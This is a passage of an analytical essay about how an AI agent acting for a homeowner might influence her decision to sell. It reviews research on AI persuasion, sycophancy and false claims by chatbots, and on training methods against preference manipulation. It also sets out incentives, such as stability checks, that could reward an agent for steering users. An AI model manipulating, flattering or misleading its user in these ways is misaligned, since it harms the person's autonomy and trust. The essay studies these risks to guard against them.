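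*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a similar experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues on the 2024 American presidential election. More than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained after a month. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris, while chatbots that argued for a voter's own candidate had little effect. The shifts reached double digits on a less familiar question, whether Massachusetts should legalise psychedelic drugs.

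*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. The study compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The models were more persuasive than every group. Among people who had opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The researchers followed up with the participants five to ten months later.

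| Topic and persuader | Effect straight afterwards | Time to follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories, AI (2024) | About 20% less belief | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Presidential candidates, AI (2025) | 2 to 3 points | 1 month | About a third |
| British policy, GPT-4o (2025) | About 10 points | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| British policy, several AI models (2026) | 12.9 points | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 points |
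| British policy, human persuaders (2026) | 7.3 points | 5 to 10 months | 0.4 points, which could be chance |

The political effects mostly fade, but not within two weeks. Suppose an agent's arguments turn 13 of every 100 homeowners from "keep" to "sell", and their new answers wear off at the rate found for GPT-4o. About 5 of the 13 would still say "sell" after a month, and probably more after a fortnight, so they would pass the stability test. This is only an illustration, because the experiments measured average ratings, not how many people kept a new answer. But most buyers would not wait long enough for most of the influence to fade.

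A shorter delay may still prevent some harm. In another of the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected neither effect, but the first donations were already gone. Similarly, if Ana signs a contract the day her agent persuades her, the house may stay sold after her wish to sell has faded.

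An influence can last without being improper. The people in Costello's experiment who still doubted their conspiracy theory two months later may simply have heard good evidence against it.

Many other studies don't show whether an AI's influence lasts, because the researchers did not follow people up. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions leaned one way, and this affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey straight afterwards. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative conversations, 1,035 people's beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, but the researchers collected ratings only immediately after the conversation. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of people who discussed the same topic with the same AI model over four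 weeks, is one source of better evidence.

### When the AI agrees with the person

An agent can also influence Ana by telling her that she is right. AI models are often sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and support whatever they already think. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which people consulted an AI about a conflict with someone else. People who talked to a sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict than people who talked to a less sycophantic one. They also trusted the model more and were more eager to use it again. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the results. The experiments measured people's stated intentions after the conversation, so we don't know how many later made up.

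Flattery does not always push people further in the direction they were leaning. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 kinds, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI for about three minutes, and everyone made a final choice. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it.

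Nevertheless, the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no conversation. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the AI to be more supportive, the 29-point gap grew to 59 points and the choices converged less, but they still ended up no further apart than without the AI. This is most likely because even a flattering adviser mentioned some things people had overlooked. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the ordinary AI to drive people apart. People chose straight after the conversation, and the study did not check their choices again later.

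These findings are more compatible than they seem, because the experiments on conflicts compared a sycophantic AI with a less sycophantic one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic AI with no AI. A sycophantic AI can be worse than a franker one and still be better than none. Flattery may also affect how people feel about a conversation more than what they conclude. In the spoken conversations studied in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), sycophancy was nearly universal and affected people's experience, but it did not influence how much their opinions changed.

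Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who had talked to the ordinary AI were 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more confident in their choices. If Koriat is right that confidence largely predicts whether someone will repeat an answer, a pleasant chat with an agent could make Ana's answer more stable without the agent trying to, which further complicates a test based on stability.

### Influence compared with what?

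To say how much an agent influenced Ana, we need something to compare her answer with. A natural definition is:

influence = the answer she gave the agent − the answer she would have given a baseline questioner

If "sell" counts as 1 and "keep" as 0, the result is 1 when the agent changed a "keep" to a "sell", −1 when it did the reverse, and 0 when it made no difference. The second term is hard to determine because Ana never met the baseline questioner.

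People can reasonably disagree about who that questioner should be. Suppose Ana is about to sell because she mistakenly believes the sale is untaxed. The agent tells her about the tax, and she decides to stay. The agent changed her answer if the baseline is a questioner who says only "Do you want to sell?", but had no influence if it is a conscientious solicitor who would also have told her about the tax. The solicitor seems the better comparison, but we chose him because he tells her what she ought to know. The baseline was meant to measure influence without judging which influences are good, and choosing the solicitor requires that judgement.

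The agent's silence can influence Ana too. If it doesn't mention the tax, she may assume there is nothing to worry about, particularly if it usually warns her about bills. A world with no agent is also a strange comparison once the agent has handled her letters for years, because without it she might have hired an accountant or talked more to her brother.

A developer can create a baseline rather than imagine one, by randomly assigning homeowners to different versions of the agent and comparing their answers. In the earlier case, 60% said "sell" after hearing about the money first and 45% after hearing about the home first. The 15-point difference is the average effect of the order. The share of people swayed by the order could be larger, because some may have moved in the opposite direction.

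The two percentages could come from very different populations. At one extreme, 15% of homeowners would say "sell" only if they heard about the money first, and the order would not affect anyone else's answer. At the other, 55% would say "sell" only with the money first, 40% only with the home first, and 5% either way. The order would then decide the answers of 95% of people, but the difference between the two percentages would still be 15 points.

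If Ana heard about the money first and said "sell", the chance that she would have said "keep" under the other order is between 25% (15 out of 60) and 92% (55 out of 60). It would be exactly 25% under Goldin and Reck's assumption that a frame never pushes anyone away from the choice it encourages, but hearing about the money first might well push a homeowner who distrusts such talk away from selling.

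### Training an AI not to change its user

Computer scientists have tried to train AI systems in ways that account for the systems' influence on people. Much of this work is on recommender systems, which choose the videos or articles people see. A system rewarded for clicks over a long period can get more reward by shifting users' tastes toward ones that are easier to satisfy.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that developers predict such changes before releasing a system. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. To decide which changes are suspicious, they compare the simulated preferences with two "safe" baselines: the preferences users started with, and those they would have developed if the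 system had shown them items at random.

The system then has to choose items that people would also have valued under the baselines. In a simulation, a system without this penalty scored 7.5 by the preferences its users ended up with, but about 0 by the ones they started with and −1.1 by the ones they would have developed with random items. Adding the penalty lowered the first score to 5.3 but raised the other two to 6.2 and 4.6. The system lost some engagement, but its choices were much closer to what its users would otherwise have wanted.

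This shows that such a penalty can work, but the users were simulated, and the researchers evaluated the penalised system with the same scores they had trained it on. They also warn against keeping preferences fixed, since people can have good reasons to change their minds. Random items are also an odd proxy for how Ana's views would develop naturally, because an agent that showed her random facts about housing would still influence her, though not in any particular direction.

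Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the AI's reason for changing people instead of penalising the change. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A user's preferences are an example. An AI in training normally earns a score that depends on its action and on the preferences that the action produces. Farquhar and colleagues replace those preferences with the ones the user would have had if the AI had taken some default action:

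ordinary score = U(action, preferences after the action)

path-specific score = U(action, preferences after the default action)

Suppose the agent could talk Ana into selling her house and then sell it. The agent would do well on the ordinary score, because she now wants the sale. The path-specific score is instead calculated from what Ana would want if she had heard no sales talk, which is to stay, so the agent does badly and gains nothing from persuading her.

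But it may still change her mind by accident, for instance if the quickest way to explain the offer is to start with the money. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only where such side effects are mostly harmless. In their own simulation of a recommender, users' tastes drifted under every version of the method and even when the system chose at random, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Developers also have to choose the default action, which brings back the baseline problem. When the system acts over more than one step, developers cannot find the effects they need by experiment alone, so they have to rely on a simulation and its assumptions.

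One of their examples shows another gap. A robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river. A robot with the path-specific score takes the long way round, but it uses the short path if the person falls in for some other reason or if it pushes them in by mistake. Similarly, an agent with no incentive to persuade Ana might still take advantage if her brother bullied her into saying "sell", or if its own careless remark led her to say it.

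### Which Ana should the AI please?

If an AI can change what people want, its designers must decide whether to count what a person wanted before the change, after it, or at some point in between. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At first, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once he believes them, he rates each further one at +100. If the AI adds up the ratings he gives at each step, the first step subtracts 100 and the next two add 200, so converting him yields a positive total after only three steps, even though he never wanted to be converted.

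They compare eight goals that designers might give an AI, and find fault with every one.

| What the AI tries to maximise | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The person's approval at each moment | It gains by making her easier to please |
| Her approval at the end, looking back | Any manipulation is fine if she approves afterwards |
| Approval by the standards she started with | It can lock in her first preferences |
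| Approval by the standards she would have developed without the AI | It can't help her develop better ones |
| Her approval at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the AI | Hardly any useful action may be possible |
| Her approval of the next step only | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| Approval by one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it |
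| A result at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences she could come to have, with no improvement left that all of them would accept | Often only inaction qualifies |

Ignoring a person's later preferences can give an AI an incentive to change them, even though it seems a good way to remove that incentive. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's in which Derek wants to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves Derek's original ambition would encourage him to write, which would lead him to wish he had never started. If it kept serving that ambition, it would hold him to a life he no longer wants.

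The last goal in the table is the most cautious, and it would suit part of what Ana's agent does. The agent may tell her about the tax, because she would probably want to know about it whether she ends up wanting to sell or to stay. But it could never sell the house, even after she had thought the matter through and clearly told it to. She might instead have come to want to stay, and the objection she would then have had would override her actual decision.

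Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept that the AI will often do nothing or judge which influences are acceptable. They are probably right, since the difficulty remained even though they assumed that the AI knew exactly what a person wanted and how each action would change it, which is much more than Ana's agent knows.

### Rewarding an AI for steady answers

Making stability a condition for action gives an agent an incentive to make people's answers more stable. Suppose the agent earns reward for completing tasks, but must ask Ana three times whether to sell and may act only if her answers match. If she says "sell" 80% of the time, all three will match 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). If the agent can influence her to say "sell" 95% of the time, they will match 86% of the time, and it will complete more tasks without learning anything more about what she wants.

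If a decision to stay also counted as a completed task, the agent would gain just as much by moving her to "keep" 95% of the time. It therefore has a reason to push her towards whichever answer is easier to make stable. It could mention a figure first, remind her of what she said last time, or avoid subjects that might unsettle her, such as the tax. It could do this without planning to manipulate her, because training will favour agents that happen to do these things if those agents complete more tasks.

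The incentive grows the longer the agent serves her. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple case in which an AI can change a person's preferences once, permanently. They prove that an AI that maximises approval at each moment will make the change if it looks far enough ahead and its average reward afterwards would be higher than the best average it could get without the change. Suppose the agent completes ten fewer tasks while it steadies Ana's opinions, then completes one more task a week from then on. It makes up the loss after ten weeks and gains every week after that.

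Making the agent short-sighted would remove this incentive but leave others, since it can repeat Ana's last answer to her in a few seconds. A better precaution is to keep the agent that carries out the sale out of the stability check, because it benefits from the result. A separate program could ask the questions, and its reward would not depend on whether the answers match. This would not undo what the agent had said to Ana earlier in the month, so someone would still have to review those conversations.

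### Honest argument and improper influence

If the agent can't avoid influencing Ana and often shouldn't try, it may be better to test only whether the agent deceived her, pressured her, or changed her mind by bypassing her reasoning. The agent could still give her honest information and arguments, however much they influenced her. This test is close to what Mele's account requires, and it doesn't depend on knowing what she would have said to someone else.

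*On The Formal Definition of Alignment*, a short forum post, states a version of this view. Its author wants an AI to supply accurate data and valid inferences but leave the choice of values to the user. When they discuss values, the AI and the user should be about equally likely to change their minds. That second condition looks unrealistic now. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the average for AI, so Ana would rarely be as persuasive as her agent, though she doesn't need to be if the agent isn't trying to win the argument.

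Deception is the easiest of the three to check, because someone can compare the agent's claims with the facts. Instructing the agent to be truthful is not enough to prevent false claims. The chatbots in Lin's election experiment were told to stick to facts but still made false statements, and they made more of them when they argued for right-leaning candidates. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

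Pressure includes threats, invented deadlines, and the daily remarks about the stairs, which were true but told Ana nothing new after the first morning. Telling her about a real deadline, such as the buyer withdrawing at noon, gives her information rather than pressuring her, but the agent should say it only once and calmly.

Bypassing is harder to define. One sign is that the method would have worked equally well whatever the facts were. A random figure can move Ana's price whether or not it relates to the house, and a misquoted record can move her towards an answer she never gave. But a sound argument about the tax should stop persuading her if the sale turns out to be untaxed.

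By this standard, even a conversation full of factual claims can be suspect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's persuasive advantage over humans came largely from the number of factual claims it made, about 37 in a conversation. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). People were responding to apparent evidence that most of them could not tell from real evidence.

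Some of the participants may have been reasoning, since it can be sensible to believe a well-informed stranger when there is no time to check, and the conversations lasted only about 14 minutes. But the result means that Ana can't be relied on to filter out her agent's mistakes. A two-week delay is useful here, whether or not she repeats her intention, because it gives her time to show the agent's figures to an accountant.

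The agent could also say less. When the researchers limited the AI to writing messages at human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than the best-prepared debaters. Such a limit should not keep Ana from hearing something important, so the agent should start with the facts that matter most to her choice and let her ask for more.

The narrower test's one serious weakness is that an agent can mislead with true statements. Suppose the agent's maker earns a commission on the sale, and the agent gives Ana twelve accurate reasons to sell and one to stay. It sets no false deadlines and each reason appeals to her judgement, so someone reading the transcript line by line might find nothing wrong. The problem is which reasons the agent chose, and a comparison across many homeowners would be more likely to expose it. If 60% of people say "sell" to agents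 that earn a commission and 45% to otherwise identical agents that don't, the developer has grounds to distrust the first group's answers, even if everything the agents said was true.

The two approaches therefore work best together. The comparison can show where influence is large, and the narrower test can help show whether it was proper. A large gap is not a concern if one agent mentions the tax and the other forgets it, because the homeowners who heard about the tax have the better answers. If the only difference is the commission, Ana's agent should not act on her "sell" until Ana knows about the commission and has heard the case for staying from someone who doesn't earn one. This holds however often she has repeated it.

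## Should the person decide how their own answers are checked?

In all the checks so far, the agent decides how to test Ana's answers. It could give her more say by showing her the answers when they conflict and letting her settle the matter. Or it could ask her how she wants it to check her answers, and then do that.

### Showing people their contradictions

Experiments on the first approach grew out of a dispute about risk. In the early 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that leads many people to break a standard rule of rational choice. The statistician Leonard Savage described the choices using 100 numbered tickets, with one drawn at random. People choose first between A and B, then between C and D.

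| Option | Ticket 1 pays | Tickets 2 to 11 pay | Tickets 12 to 100 pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| D | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people choose A over B, which makes them rich for certain, and D over C, which offers a much bigger prize at almost the same odds. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they shouldn't affect either choice. On tickets 1 to 11, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D. Savage's "sure-thing principle" therefore implies that anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Savage himself first chose A and D, but after laying out the tickets he switched to C and wrote that he had corrected an error.

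In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave participants arguments for and against the principle, and few of those who had broken it changed their choices. In a second experiment, participants read the arguments before choosing. Participants found the argument against the principle more convincing, yet most of their choices in the Allais problem obeyed the principle. Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated the test in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, with 147 people and money at stake. Participants again often stuck to choices that broke the principle, and they regarded those choices as reasonable in the circumstances.

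People revise more often when the conflict is easier to see. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell University students to make imaginary retirement investments. The researchers presented the same choices in several ways, for example as a two-stage gamble and as a single gamble with the same overall odds. When a student's answers conflicted, the computer displayed both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently or whether the answers should be the same. Students could change one answer, both or neither.

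The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later made their conflicting answers consistent 46% of the time. When shown pairs of answers that already agreed, they changed them only 1.9% of the time, so a chance to revise does not by itself make people revise. Over the two sessions, the rate at which students contradicted themselves fell from 22.4% of possible cases to 8.4%. But some students chose differently at a later stage depending on whether they had turned down a safe option earlier, and this kind of contradiction was about as common at the end (14.2%) as at the start (13.9%). These students may have considered the earlier choice and decided that it mattered.

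When students changed an answer, they tended to move towards the riskier investment. In the statistical model that Benjamin and colleagues fitted to the data, this shift comes from students making fewer mistakes, not from their becoming more willing to take risks.

The revised answers were only slightly more stable than the first ones. Students' initial choices matched across the two sessions 68% of the time, and their reconsidered choices matched 72% of the time. Most students faced different sums of money in the second session, but even among those who faced the same sums, the figures were 73% and 78%. The agent should therefore allow for the possibility that Ana may resolve a conflict one way today and differently next month.

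### How hard does the procedure push?

People may remove a contradiction because they have reconsidered, or because someone in authority has pointed it out. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to separate these two reasons by first asking 110 people, mostly undergraduates, which rules they wanted to follow. One rule was that someone who prefers A to B, and B to C, should choose A over C. For each of six such rules, participants could let a computer apply the rule for them or choose for themselves, and about 85% chose the computer. But in their own choices, people who had accepted a rule broke it as often as people who had not.

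Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed people each rule beside the choices that broke it, and let them change either. They did the same with six absurd rules, each the opposite of a sensible one. One absurd rule was that someone who prefers A to B, and B to C, should choose C over A. Only about 10% of people accepted the absurd rules, but their revisions give an idea of how readily people follow any rule an experimenter shows them.

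| What people did about a conflict | Sensible rules (468 conflicts) | Absurd rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Gave up the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Changed both, or changed their choices and still broke the rule | 3% | 11% |

Among people who removed the conflict by changing one side, 79% changed their choices to fit the rule when it was sensible, and 36% did so when it was absurd. Those who accepted an absurd rule may have been unusually confused or obliging. But people who had accepted both a sensible rule and its opposite also favoured the sensible one, so differences between the people in each group don't fully explain the gap.

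In the laboratory, then, people did more than obey, but the online results are more worrying. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave 500 people a single, more complicated rule, closely related to Savage's principle, and its opposite. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31%. Those who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the rule as to give it up, while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. So people who make their choices more consistent have not always thought more deeply about them.

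The presentation matters too. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports criticism that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design may exaggerate the appeal of the rules. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* describes an experiment that displayed the gambles in other ways. Fewer people initially accepted the rules, and those who broke a rule were more likely to give it up and keep their choices.

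Ana on her phone is probably more like the online participants than the ones in the laboratory, and an agent that talks to her could put more pressure on her than a screen could. In a 1968 study that Benjamin and colleagues review, Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed rules of choice with business executives for about half an hour, and most of their choices ended up consistent with the rules. Later researchers avoided such discussions because they feared the experimenter might unintentionally steer people. Ana's agent should put her two answers side by side, say when she gave each and what she was talking about at the time, and ask what she wants to do. It should also tell her that both answers may make sense. She might want to sell if her brother finds a home of his own and to stay if he doesn't.

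### The view from manywhere

If Ana looks at her two answers and picks one, the agent has a third answer, which may depend on her mood as much as the others did. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) offer a reason to give this third answer more weight in *The view from Manywhere*. They imagine someone who often lunches at a restaurant with large, tempting desserts that leave him sleepy in the afternoon. Whether he orders one depends on things like the weather, his colleagues and how close the dessert is to his table.

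An economist could define what is good for a person choosing dessert as whatever he wants at that moment, which Lecouteux and Mitrouchev call the view from somewhere. Or the economist could try to work out what he would want if he were free of influences on his choice, which they call the view from nowhere. They think the first leaves people open to manipulation and the second lets the economist decide based on their own opinion about dessert. They want the person to consider the choice both as the one at the table and as the one who will be at his desk at three o'clock, each of whom can make fair demands on the other. They place authority in this ability to confront one's own conflicting judgements across contexts, and call it the view from manywhere.

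Lecouteux and Mitrouchev apply their view to a famous experiment by Tversky and Kahneman on an outbreak expected to kill 600 people. When the sure option was worded as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When the same option was worded as "400 people will die", 22% chose it. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev want someone who has read one wording to be able to consider the other before deciding. They don't claim that either wording brings out the right answer, or that people must answer both the same way.

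Their standard for comparing situations concerns what a person has noticed:

unnoticed influences = everything that affects the choice, minus everything the person is aware of

One situation is better than another if it lacks at least one of the other's unnoticed influences and adds none. Suppose Ana's answer depends on the price, the stairs and the agent mentioning the money before the home, but she is aware of only the first two. If the agent tells her about the order, no unnoticed influence remains, and her situation has improved whether or not she changes her answer. The standard doesn't rank two situations when each has an unnoticed influence that the other lacks, for example if the agent could tell her about the order or about its maker's commission, but not both. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest starting with whichever influence affects people more.

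This suits an agent because the agent doesn't have to know which answer is right, and Ana doesn't have to be consistent. It also explains why her third answer is special. She knew about the other two when she gave it, but she gave each of those without knowing what she would say in different circumstances.

But the standard works only if someone knows what affects the choice. Ana's agent can only guess, and it can't see its own influence on her well. Knowing about an influence may also fail to remove it, as when someone reads about nicotine and keeps smoking. And Ana's comparison of her answers has a context too, although a better-informed one, because she makes it on a particular day, in a particular mood, and after reading one answer before the other.

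### Is there a true preference underneath?

The economist Robert Sugden thinks there may be nothing Ana wanted all along, and so nothing for her third answer to reveal. He has argued about this with Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who defends "nudges", which are changes in how someone presents a choice, such as a new default. Sunstein's test for a good nudge is whether it makes people better off, as judged by themselves.

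Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes the main exchange. Sunstein describes Mary, whose default is a cheap health plan with limited cover, which she prefers and has no wish to change. In a parallel world where her default is an expensive plan with better cover, she prefers that one. Another of his examples is Thomas, who is seriously ill and agrees to an operation if his doctor emphasizes what he could lose by refusing it, but declines if the doctor emphasizes what he could lose by having it. Mary and Thomas are both pleased with the result either way.

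Sunstein accepts that people's own judgement can't settle which of two nudges to use, because they would approve of either. Somebody has to ask directly which one is better for them. He maintains that their judgement still rules out nudges they would regret.

Sugden replies that, shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a medical website that emphasises the risks and wish he had refused. His approval, like his choice, depended on the doctor's framing. To say which judgement counts, Sunstein would need a preference that stays the same under every framing, and Sugden sees no good psychological evidence that people have one beneath their biases.

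Måns Abrahamson argues in *Permissible preference purification* (2023) that economists can keep using true preferences as a standard even if some true preferences vary with context. He says they should find out why a particular choice varied, because the reason determines whether anyone may correct it. If Ana said "sell" to one version of the question because she had misread 300,000 as 3,000,000, the agent can correct her without any theory of her hidden self. If one version reminded her of the bills and the other of the garden, she made no error either time. Goldin and Reck draw no conclusion about what such a person prefers.

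Abrahamson's approach seems right for misreadings, and Sugden's for many of the remaining cases. When the students at Cornell changed an answer, 46% said they had made a mistake the first time, and 38% said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take the second reply as a sign that the students had come to understand their preferences better. It could equally mean that the students formed new preferences during the experiment.

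Ana's agent can leave open whether her third answer was there all along. Sugden's objection counts against claiming that it was, but the agent can still let her decide, since a person can settle a question that had no answer before.

### Letting Ana choose the procedure

Ana could also decide how the agent should treat her answers in general. Suppose over a month she says "sell", then "keep", then "keep" again. An agent that follows her first answer sells the house. One that follows her latest or most frequent answer keeps it. One that acts only when all three answers agree also keeps it, because it does nothing. Whoever picks the rule may therefore be deciding whether she sells, and Ana has a better claim to make that decision than her agent or its developer.

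She may also know which rule suits her. She may want the agent to hold her to her first answer if she decides well at first and then talks herself out of things, or to ask again if she gives first answers to please people. Or she may simply not want the agent to ask twice, because she finds it insulting or because thinking about leaving her parents' house upsets her and she would like to do it only once.

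If she chooses the rule after giving her three answers, she can see which result each rule leads to, so choosing a rule amounts to deciding whether to sell. The agent might as well ask her that directly. If she chooses before answering, she is choosing a procedure, but it may later produce a result she objects to. The agent then has to choose between her earlier decision and her later one.

### Binding one's later self

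Homer's Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. Philosophers and doctors therefore call it a "Ulysses contract" when people ask others to ignore what they will say later.

The closest modern equivalent is a psychiatric advance directive that asks for treatment even if the person refuses it at the time. People write psychiatric advance directives while they are well, to record how doctors should treat them during a future episode of mental illness. With the form in Washington State's law, they can decide in advance how much a later refusal will count. They mark whether they want to be able to cancel the directive while they lack capacity, and the form includes a warning that giving up that ability may mean being treated over their objections.

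Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in Britain with bipolar disorder, which causes periods of mania and depression. Of the 565 who explained their view of these self-binding directives, 82% were in favour, mostly because they expected their thinking to be distorted when they became ill. They knew this from experience, whereas Margo signed her document before she had dementia. People with bipolar disorder can also list warning signs, such as several nights without sleep followed by wild spending, and can say after they recover whether they still approve of the directive.

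The arrangement depends on telling illness from a change of mind. If a patient is well and has come to dislike a drug, a doctor who treats the refusal as a symptom is using the directive against the person who wrote it. Somebody has to judge the patient's capacity at the time of the refusal, so the earlier endorsement is not enough on its own.

People can sometimes bind themselves even when nobody doubts their capacity. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme lets gamblers bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and they can't cancel early. This seems acceptable partly because someone who changes their mind in the second month loses so little by going a few more months without gambling.

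The case for binding Ana is weaker. She has never sold a house, so she is guessing how she will feel on the morning of the signing. If she later said "keep", no illness would explain the change, and if the agent held her to "sell", she would lose her home. She can get most of the value of a Ulysses contract without being bound. She can ask the agent to remind her of her reasons or, if the deadline allows, to make her sleep on it before she pulls out. These instructions cover how the agent talks to her, and she can still stop the sale.

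A request not to be asked twice is much less of a problem, because it doesn't require the agent to override anything she says later, and she can withdraw it whenever she likes. The agent loses some evidence about how firm her answer is, but she is entitled to take that risk with her own house. The agent should still tell her if it learns about a tax she didn't know of, because giving her a new fact is different from repeating the question.

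### Who checks the endorsement?

When Ana chooses how her answers are checked, she is answering another of the agent's questions. If the agent distrusts her answer "sell" because it may depend on how the question was worded, it has the same reason to distrust her answer "hold me to my first answer". To check that second answer, it would need another procedure, which she would also have to endorse, and so on without end.

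Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) discusses a similar regress in theories based on what an idealised version of a person would value, such as the full-information view. Different ways of idealising someone may lead to different values. Asking the idealised person which way is best is circular, because we would first have to know which idealised person to ask. Asking the actual person avoids this circularity, but their opinions about which way is best may be vague, inconsistent or mistaken, and such faults were the reason for turning to an idealised self.

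Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self automatically has authority over us. People can choose whether and how far to treat the results of some process as authoritative, but they make this choice rather than discover that it was already correct. On this view, Ana's actual endorsement can stop the regress as a decision ends a deliberation. Her endorsement gives the agent permission to use the procedure, but it does not show that the procedure is a good one.

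If Ana can authorize a procedure by an unchecked decision, it is hard to see why she can't authorize the sale in the same way. For most tasks she can, so if she tells the agent to book a plumber, it should book one. Endorsing the procedure separately is useful for large decisions because she can do it early, on a calm day, before anyone has made an offer, and can easily revise her endorsement later. The agent should make sure she understands what the procedure would do in a few cases, including one in which she changes her mind, and then accept her endorsement without further checks.

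A general method that a person endorses doesn't always outrank their particular answer, either. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people whose choices broke a sensible rule changed the choices more often than they gave up the rule, but in 13% of conflicts they gave up the rule, and in 37% they kept both. If the rule Ana chose requires the agent to sell and she is horrified, she has learned something about the rule.

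### Approval that the procedure produced

The agent could instead ask Ana at the end whether she was happy with how it had treated her answers. By then she would know what the procedure was like, which she could only imagine beforehand. But a procedure that changes people may also change what they think of it. Mary is content with either health plan, and Beth, the professor whose values the brainwashers replaced, approved of the result completely. If three weeks of questions turned Ana into someone who wants to sell, she may well be grateful for them.

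Suppose that 90% of homeowners who decide to sell approve of the agent's questions, and so do 90% of those who decide to stay. Ana's approval is then no evidence that she made the better decision. It does show that she is not among the minority who resented the process, which is useful to know. Sunstein gives people's own judgement roughly this limited role.

One reply is to require the person's approval both before and after the procedure. The procedure cannot have caused the earlier approval, though the agent's description of it may have, and the later approval comes from someone who has been through it. A procedure that the person approves of only afterwards deserves suspicion. Requiring both would exclude Beth's brainwashing, which the dean arranged in secret, but it would also exclude some things people are right to be glad of, such as a blunt conversation they would have avoided if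 they had known it was coming.

Sugden's reply about Thomas and the medical website suggests a further check. Before Ana is asked whether she approves, the agent could show her the strongest reasons for the option she rejected and a record of what it had told her and when. If she still approves, her approval doesn't depend entirely on the framing that led to her decision. Someone other than the agent should ask her, because people tend to be polite about a helper when speaking to it.

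### Choosing the wrong method

People can be wrong about which method works even when nobody has influenced their endorsement of it. Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people know how best to tell an AI what they want in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. In their main analysis, 267 people each made 13 choices between gambles and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them in similar cases. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices, and another received the written instructions. Participants decided which copy should act for them, with real money at stake. They then made 13 new choices, so the researchers could compare both copies' choices with each person's own.

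| What the AI received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

As few as two well-chosen examples were about as informative as the instructions. People's instructions seem to have left out things they could have said, since the AI-written descriptions did almost as well as the choices themselves. The disadvantage of instructions was greatest for people whose choices showed patterns like the one Allais discovered, perhaps because what they wanted was harder to put into words.

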